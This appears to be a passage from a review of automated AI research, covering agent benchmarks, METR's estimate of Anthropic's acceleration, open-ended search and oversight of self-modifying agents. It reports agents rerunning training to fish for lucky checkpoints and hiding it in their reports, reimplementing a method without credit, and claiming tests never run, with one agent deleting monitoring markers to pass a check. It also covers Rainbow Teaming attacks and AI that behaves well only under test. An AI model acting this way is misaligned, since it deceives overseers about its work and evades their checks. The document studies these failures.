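A fixed target can be something other than speed. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and reports that these agents outperform human researchers on this problem. The AI Scientist, by contrast, is given only a field or theme and has to choose its own questions.

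Clune and his co-authors described the system in *Nature* in March 2026. It works in four phases:

1. It builds up an archive of research ideas, each with an experimental plan, and discards any that are too similar to published work.
2. It writes and runs the experiments. In the open-ended mode, it first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it explores several versions of the code and continues from the most promising one.
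3. It writes a paper from its notes and charts and searches for relevant work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision.

To test the system on human reviewers, the researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. The organizers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two scored below it. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had planned.

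The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent for the main conference. At that rate, at least one of three average workshop submissions would be accepted 97 per cent of the time. The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not that its papers were typically as good as the human ones. The researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. The accepted paper also reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on ideas that had not worked.

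People chose which outputs to take forward at each stage but did not edit the papers. The researchers argue that without this selection the system would still have written the same papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is reasonable, but because of the selection, one success in three is not the system's own success rate. A laboratory using such a system would need someone to find the good papers.

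The automated reviewer can't yet do that reliably. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, was 66 per cent, the same as that of human reviewers in an earlier study. But it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers had wrongly accepted only 17 per cent. The researchers also used this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer models and more computing. The trend may be real, but the reviewer's scores are weak evidence that the papers are good, because it wrongly accepts so many.

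The researchers list other weaknesses, including naive ideas, code that did not implement the idea, errors in experiments and inaccurate citations. They also say it is unclear whether AI systems can produce ideas comparable to the great conceptual leaps in science. The workshop test took place in 2025, so better models may now make fewer coding errors. It is harder to say whether their ideas are better, because that requires the kind of judgement that was difficult for models in *TASTE*.

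### How open-ended these systems are

A search can be open-ended even when people choose its target. The aim of Go never changes, but Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for professional players. By the same standard, AlphaEvolve could be open-ended for chip designers as long as they keep being surprised by its results and learning from them.

The available evidence suggests that such searches start to repeat themselves fairly soon. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four similar systems on problems from mathematics and programming contests. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose as the run went on in all but three cases. Some of the repeated lines may be routine code that many programs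 need, but that would not explain the rise so easily.

Adjusting numerical settings was the most common change, often combined with other types in the same edit. Edits that altered a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. For the mathematical problems, Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted their settings with a standard tuning method, using up to 24 tests for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. The later part of such a run may therefore add little beyond what ordinary tuning could achieve.

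Higher scores did not always mean better programs either. On one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve's visible score rose while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. All these runs lasted only 100 rounds, and none used AlphaEvolve, so longer searches with stronger models may repeat themselves less.

Recursive says its system uses principles of open-ended algorithms, but it chose benchmarks with clear scores that are hard to cheat. It compares its results with those of people and other systems, but these comparisons can't show how much the open-ended parts contributed. In an interview with Brandom (2026), *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, Socher gave a clearer example of open-endedness. One AI looks for prompts that make another behave badly, the second learns to resist them, and the first has to find new ones, so each keeps changing the other's problem. By contrast,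 the speedrun stays the same however well the system does, and SOL-ExecBench has an estimated upper limit.

The AI Scientist comes closer to open-ended research, because it chooses its own questions and keeps an archive of ideas. But people set the theme. The published test also covers only three papers, far too few to show whether its ideas keep changing or begin to repeat.

#### Improvement and self-improvement

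Socher also separates automated research from recursive self-improvement (RSI). He told Brandom that asking an AI to make something better is "just improvement", though people often assume it is RSI. In the July talk, he said that true RSI requires an AI that recognizes its own shortcomings, has access to everything that produced it, including its pre-training, reinforcement learning and scaffold, and uses that access to update the entire system in its next version. Socher called Recursive's three results an important milestone but "not actual RSI".

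By this definition, none of the systems in this section improves itself recursively. Autoresearch trains a small model that plays no part in the research. Recursive's system wrote better training code and kernels, but its published results do not include a new version of the system built with them. Even AIDE², which rewrites research agents, did not change the model's weights.

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is the closest case to self-improvement, because it shortened the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve depends on. However, engineers chose the kernel and put the new code into use. Training Gemini 1 per cent faster also saves money for other experiments, but it does not by itself make the next model better at finding faster kernels.

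## Comparisons with human researchers and measurements inside laboratories

Recursive's system beat the record on the NanoGPT speedrun, which many people had worked on for an unknown number of hours. Such a record can't show whether an agent does better research than a person for the same effort. To test that, an experimenter has to give both the same problem and budget. Finding out whether AI speeds up a whole company requires measuring the company's progress over several years.

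### Short and long budgets

*RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) made an early comparison between AI agents and human experts. The test comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and consists of seven machine learning engineering problems, such as speeding up a GPU kernel. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, and agents based on the best models of the time worked on the same problems.

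| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored about twice as high |

The agents wrote and tested solutions much faster than people. An agent could try a dozen changes in the first hour, which an expert might spend reading the code. But an agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, and it will mostly find the same ones again on a second attempt. The experts kept learning about the problem, so they gained more from extra hours.

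By 2026, agents made much better use of long time budgets, at least on problems with a fixed score. In Prime Intellect's tests, Claude Fable 5 made about half of its progress on the speedrun after the first day. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute for experiments more efficiently than the best human expert.

### Inventing a training method

Agents did much worse when they had to come up with a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Epoch took a recent paper that the models had not seen and tested whether an agent could invent something that worked as well as the paper's method. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could use any new way of training a model further after its initial training, as long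 as it beat a strong existing method.

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, the equivalent of one GPU running for about four months, and no internet access. Fable's method brought no improvement. Sol's brought a small one, apparently because Sol copied earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out the part of the gain that came from breaking the task's rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent.

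That excluded part came from luck. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and the records of their reasoning show that they recognized this would inflate their results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both agents also described their new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents saved.

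Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem.

The test has covered only one method so far, and Epoch chose a method that had worked. The comparison leaves out the many human projects that produce nothing as good as SDPO. The results show that the agents fell far short of a successful paper, but not how they compare with a typical research team on the same budget. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

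### Two unpublished papers

InnovationEval gave the agents a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provided no such score. They asked an agent to write its own paper on the central question of each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

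This method avoids a weakness of The AI Scientist's workshop test, which relied on ordinary peer review. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, and found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the successes. The original authors, by contrast, had spent months on the question and could judge whether the agent had made progress.

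The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs, and full access to the web. It completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
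| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agent's initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. It then tested them on small datasets it had hand-picked or generated, and treated the negative results as findings. In both projects it abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward. It also left more than half of its model budget unspent, although it could see how much remained.

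The agent also had AI reviewers read its drafts. Over dozens of rounds, they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning its experiments. These models were therefore better at detecting a weak result than at working out what to do about it.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. But the scores were low enough that a modest bias would not have changed the decision. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it showed nearly all the same faults.

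### Where agents beat researchers

Agents have already done better than people on well-defined problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that looked for ways to reduce ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

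The results are easier to reconcile when the feedback and the human competition are set side by side:

| Test | Feedback during the work | Human competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten alignment failures | A measure of each failure | Ideas from 28 researchers | Agents' best methods ahead |
| InnovationEval | A score that varied between training runs | A successful published method | 15% of the human gain |
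| Unpublished papers | Comments from AI reviewers | Two papers that took months | Both rejected |

If an agent can measure how often a model flatters its users, it can try many remedies and keep whichever works, without knowing in advance which are promising. When the score is noisy and training runs are long, each try takes longer and the agent learns less from it, so it has to choose its experiments well and persist with a good idea that fails at first. In an open-ended project, it must also decide what would count as an answer. Models barely did better than guessing at a related task in *TASTE*.

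The human baselines differ as well. Supplying an idea takes much less work than developing it for months, so beating 28 researchers' ideas is a lower bar than matching a finished paper. The tests also used different models, so feedback can't explain all the differences in their results. Still, the faults appeared in more than one model and scaffold.

Epoch found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. In an October 2026 round, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model that completes two-thirds of a task may save a colleague many hours, but the colleague still has to find and finish the rest.

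### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI could therefore greatly speed up a laboratory's work before it could run a laboratory. The most thorough outside attempt to measure this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

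METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
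| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR suggests that the result with all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

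Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once the calculation included Anthropic's recent internal models. The data from public models alone could still reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

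The public can check only part of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal, and it says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside group with access to confidential data is a better source than the company alone, but the 80 per cent is still a judgement that other researchers can't reproduce.

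AECI is a constructed scale, so ten points near the top may not take the same amount of research as ten points lower down. A doubling of the slope is good evidence that scores are rising faster, but it doesn't mean Anthropic makes twice as many discoveries a year.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's own figures are larger but measure different things. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

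In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic assumptions that, given the increase in code, coding agents still make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A large increase in code can produce a smaller increase in research output. For example, if research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code and everything else is unchanged, eight times the code gives twice the output.

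Staff at Anthropic informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster, but they were slower with the tools. METR (2026) also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Today's tools are much better than those of early 2025, but that doesn't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

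Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

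OpenAI gave a more specific example in July, when it said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page technical document for these models doesn't mention this contribution. Saving several weeks on one model is a meaningful gain, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out a general speedup from it without knowing how long the work usually takes or how much help Sol needed.

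### From faster models to faster researchers

A twofold increase in progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through both more training compute and better software, such as training methods that use the compute more efficiently. If the growth in compute doesn't change, software has to provide all of the acceleration:

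```
c = growth rate of training compute
s = old growth rate of software efficiency
n = new growth rate of software efficiency

c + n = 2 × (c + s)
n / s = 2 + c / s
```

If compute previously contributed half as much growth as software, software must now improve 2.5 times as fast, or three times as fast if the two contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute. If compute is fixed, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and each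 new one takes more work.

Cotra compares the tenfold effect to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many staff would usually achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but this agreement is weak confirmation, since both numbers are very uncertain and hers depends heavily on the chosen model.

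In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new standards, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had generally overestimated the amount. If software has contributed most of the growth, c / s is small and software needs to improve only a little more than twice as fast. By Cotra's reasoning, the increase in labour would then be closer to fourfold than ninefold, before allowing for harder problems.

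Kaplan's statement suggests that software is a more important target for automation, but it doesn't show that machines have produced the improvements. People devised the Transformer, the largest of the earlier gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Kaplan still described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which matters when explaining the acceleration.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

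Training a finished model and running experiments are separate uses of compute, so steady growth in one doesn't rule out a surge in the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

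```
software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

double the labour only:       2^0.55 = 1.46 times the progress
double both labour and compute:    2 = 2.00 times the progress
```

In this example, extra labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50 per cent once the extra compute is counted, but infers this from what Anthropic had reason to do rather than from its actual spending. The conclusion also depends on how credit is divided, because if Anthropic bought the extra compute to test additional ideas that AI had given its researchers, part of that compute's effect could reasonably count as AI's.

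In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025.

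This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR agrees that other factors probably influenced it. It is harder to judge whether the same factors have sustained the pace through 2026. METR thinks AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons from the public report, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's.

A change in model size may also have contributed, since the Mythos models are larger than the Opus models that preceded them. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. This would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one than METR's main estimate. The chart has few points, and several curves can fit them.

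Earlier forecasts give a rough sense of how surprising the result was. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, was at least 1.5. So people who disagree about the cause can still agree that progress was faster than many specialists had predicted.

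A single speedup doesn't show that each improvement will lead to an even faster one. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argued in September that AI's effect on its own development would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, a claim that METR's later data call into question. But the essay's main argument is about diminishing returns, which are compatible with a period of doubled progress. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI's help would have to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

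Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the results rule out the sceptical view that a shortage of experimental compute already makes extra labour almost useless. If it did, AI labour could not have doubled the rate of progress. A shortage could still become a serious limit later. This reasoning assumes that AI labour caused the doubling, so Tadepalli's objection weakens it. Davidson adds that anyone who gives AI less credit must accept that something else recently made progress easier.

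### Assistance and replacement

A laboratory can become faster, whatever the cause, without machines having learned to run it. An engineer who asks Claude to run forty experiments overnight and reads the results in the morning may do a week's work in a day, but still decides which question to ask and which result to trust. Theano also made researchers faster by taking over their calculus, but they still decided what to build.

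METR's results can be compatible with the failures found by Owen and Bye and by Kirgis and colleagues. In those tests, agents had to complete a project alone, and one bad early decision could spoil days of competent engineering. At Anthropic, a person can notice the mistake and redirect the agent, so a model that is a poor independent researcher could still be a very valuable assistant.

Testing Clune's claim about replacement requires comparing a team of people using AI with an AI system that makes its own decisions, with similar budgets and the same standard for judging their work. If the AI system did better, that would be direct evidence that a machine can replace the human part of the research process. METR's data can't provide this evidence because they compare Anthropic with its own past, when its staff had weaker models and different amounts of compute.

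AECI also doesn't show where a model's improvements came from. A score could rise because an agent discovered a new learning rule, because engineers tried more versions of an old one, or because Anthropic bought better training environments. Only the first would be a clear case of a machine finding a better component. Code written by Claude is similarly ambiguous evidence, since an engineer may have specified the design and Claude may only have implemented it.

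Research can also get faster without being open-ended. Benchmarks measure progress on tasks that people have already chosen, and a company could raise its scores through a lot of ordinary tuning. A laboratory could check whether its research was open-ended in Hughes and colleagues' sense by recording which research directions came from its models and asking its staff to predict each result before the experiment ran.

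## Predicting and overseeing open-ended systems

Research is open-ended only if researchers cannot predict all of its results. This unpredictability also makes open-ended systems hard to test for safety, because testers mostly look for failures that somebody has already imagined. For example, nobody can write a test for the misuse of a tool that a system has not yet invented.

Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, an inspector who tests a system once and leaves will predict its later output less well than one who keeps watching. This is a reason to monitor such systems continuously rather than test them only once before release. But the definition covers only what the observer has chosen to predict, so an inspector who can forecast a research agent's scores may still know little about how it achieves them.

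Learned parts can also be harder to inspect than the parts they replace. An engineer can read the formula for Adam in a minute, while VeLO's rule is spread across the weights of neural networks. Luo had to repeatedly erase the memory in DeepMind's discovered learning rule and see what stopped working to find out what the memory was for. Automated search can also produce readable code. Lion fits in three lines, and the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites ordinary Python. But readable code can still be hard to understand, and Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which parts of AIDE²'s final agent made it better even though they had its complete code.

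### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, asked whether people can constrain an open-ended search enough to make its products safe without losing its creativity. They distinguish three levels of goals and illustrate them by treating biological evolution as if someone had started it to produce beneficial intelligence:

| Level | Meaning | In the evolution example |
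|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the experimenter wants, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents pursue | Food, sex and other things that once helped people reproduce |

In an ordinary search, the reward closely matches what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for instance, rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something valuable, so the designer has only indirect influence, like the regulator of an economy. The agents may then develop goals that work badly in new surroundings. For example, hunger kept people's ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

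Much research on AI safety tries to close these gaps. A common example is an imaginary superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and takes over the planet's resources to make more of them. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that one gap has been good for people. Humans can question the drives they inherited, use birth control, and care about justice or art more than the number of their descendants. It might therefore be desirable for AI agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them.

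People approve of birth control as an outcome of evolution because they judge it by human values. A designer who had run evolution to maximize reproduction would consider it a loss of control, and the designers of an open-ended AI system could end up in the same position.

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals within 30 generations. But an effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia damaged its ecosystems without solving the intended problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that researchers should be humble about predicting such effects. Breeders could choose which animals reproduced in every generation, but nobody could recall the toads after their release. This difference is a reason to keep an open-ended search contained and select among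 its products before releasing any. These precautions would not be enough if an AI agent could recognize a test and behave well only while it lasted.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations, but they propose several experiments:

- Researchers could run a search for a fixed time, make several copies of it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies reached similar results, people could at least predict the kinds of things the search would produce.
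- A search using MAP-Elites could try to fill some cells of its grid without ever finding a high-scoring solution for certain forbidden ones. This is harder than deleting dangerous results afterwards, but it matters when merely testing a candidate can cause harm, as when a robot damages itself.
- Researchers could train walkers with POET and then change the physics of the simulation. The change would stand in for the move from a simulator to the real world, where the paper expects many of the near-term failures.

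The paper also calls for automatic ways to interpret new architectures. Current methods are often manual and tailored to particular kinds of network. If a search produced a new kind, understanding it might take enormous effort, as the long and unfinished study of the human brain suggests.

### Whether safeguards should come first

Clune had already written in 2019 that his preferred route to general AI, an AI-generating algorithm, might be more dangerous than building it by hand. Such an algorithm is meant to become a runaway process, and the researcher who adds the last missing ingredient might not realize it until later. Its designers would also have less control over the resulting AI's values. In a competitive simulated world, for example, agents might evolve deception or violence because these helped them survive. People would probably also understand such an AI less well than one they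 had assembled piece by piece, although Clune conceded that this difference might not matter much because ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand.

Some of these concerns apply less directly to current systems. The self-modifying agents of 2025 and 2026 run on language models trained on human writing, and didn't evolve from simple replicators in a competitive world. Their published gains have also come in small steps, as AIDE²'s did. The concern about understanding these agents remains, because a search can change an agent much faster than a person can study it.

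Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that people will need open-ended discovery to manage the risks of superhuman AI, much as societies develop norms and institutions to govern increasingly capable people. They also insist that humans must be the most important observers for safety. An AI system with a larger memory than people have could keep learning from its own output after they had lost track of it. By their definition, the system would then no longer be open-ended for people, though it still produced new things.

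This suggests that experts may no longer be able to oversee a system if they keep studying its output and their predictions stop improving. This warning sign could come too late, though, and a system that has merely become random would show it too.

The 2025 position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* puts more weight on the risks. It argues that systems which keep changing themselves are harder to keep aligned, predictable and under control, and that developers should address these problems before deployment. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, expect open-ended systems to help produce safeguards. Researchers could partly satisfy both views by developing safeguards on small, contained systems, as Ecoffet and colleagues proposed.

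### Precautions for agents that modify themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine contained its agents by running them in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can do to the computer around it, and by stopping any run that exceeded a time limit. The agents could change their own Python code but not the language model's weights. The researchers also monitored the changes, and the archive recorded which version each agent came from.

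Each precaution covers a different kind of failure. A sandbox can stop a faulty agent from deleting files elsewhere, but it doesn't help once somebody copies the agent's code into a product. Freezing the weights prevents the search from training a more capable model, but the agent can still improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its coding score while using the same model.

Human review proved useful in one of the project's side experiments. Some agents had claimed to run tests that they never ran, so the researchers asked the system to reduce such false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and then passed the check. The researchers found the cause by reading the recorded changes. The sandbox had worked as intended, since the agent stayed within its permitted area when it changed how its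 behaviour was measured.

Changes become harder for people to review as searches grow. A person can look through the 80 new agents of one Darwin Gödel Machine run, but a run of the Red Queen Gödel Machine can include thousands of evaluations. *Hyperagents* describes precautions including sandboxes, resource limits and human oversight, but warns that they may not be enough for more capable systems, which could modify themselves faster than people can audit or interpret the changes. If an AI reviewer took over the auditing, people would then have to check the reviewer, and the saturated paper reviewer in the Red Queen experiments shows how a search can get past an AI reviewer.

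### Searching for failures

Open-ended methods can also help people find a system's weaknesses before its users do. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), including Rocktäschel and Raileanu, built *Rainbow Teaming* to search for varied inputs that make a language model behave unsafely. Like MAP-Elites, it sorts inputs into a grid, here by kind of harm and style of attack, and keeps the most effective input found so far in each cell. The grid is meant to keep the attacks varied, because human testers tend to think of familiar ones and a search for the single most effective attack may keep returning versions of the same trick.

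The method found attack prompts that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against every model tested. The researchers then retrained a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, to refuse such prompts. On prompts held back from the retraining, the success rate fell from about 92 per cent to below 1 per cent, and the model's general abilities hardly changed. This is good evidence that a search for variety can improve safety, because the researchers tested whether retraining on the attacks made the model safer, as well as whether the attacks worked.

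A second search of the retrained model still found weaknesses, though far fewer. The very low figure therefore applies only to attacks like the earlier ones. People also chose the grid's rows and columns, so the method can miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. Repeating the search after each repair helps with new attacks within the grid, but not with failures outside it.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

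An AI company that hands research to its own models has to oversee far more than one experiment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, treats automated AI research as a danger because it could very quickly bring on the other dangers in the policy, such as help with biological weapons.

Anthropic can reach the policy's threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. The second way requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

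Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives an example in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year:

```
normal year:             3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute
two years' progress:     9 × 9 = 81 times
if compute still grows only threefold:
    needed from algorithms:   81 / 3 = 27 times
```

Algorithms would then have to make three years' worth of improvement in one year. Both Cotra and the policy distinguish this from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

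Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor. An executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that reaching the threshold now commits the company to pursue goals in a public safety plan, including logging all critical development work, using AI to check the logs for problems, and starting ambitious security projects. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

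Using AI to review the logs raises the problem of who checks the AI's work. The policy's industry-wide recommendations acknowledge that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. They call for very high standards of evidence in that case.

#### Whether Anthropic has reached it

Outside reviewers had doubted Anthropic's evidence before the threshold came close. In May, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. In that report, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August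 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

Several documents then took different positions on the threshold within a week. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three by Anthropic:

| Date in November 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the month | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
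| 5 November | METR's review of the August risk report | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it already |
| 9 November | Technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner notes that the last two positions are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to reach the threshold before any current model does.

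Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed the threshold, citing METR's estimate of a doubled pace. The doubling is uncertain, and critics such as Tadepalli dispute how much of it is due to AI. But the company may have crossed the threshold even if AI's share is smaller, because the threshold requires only that it be plausible that automation plays a substantial role.

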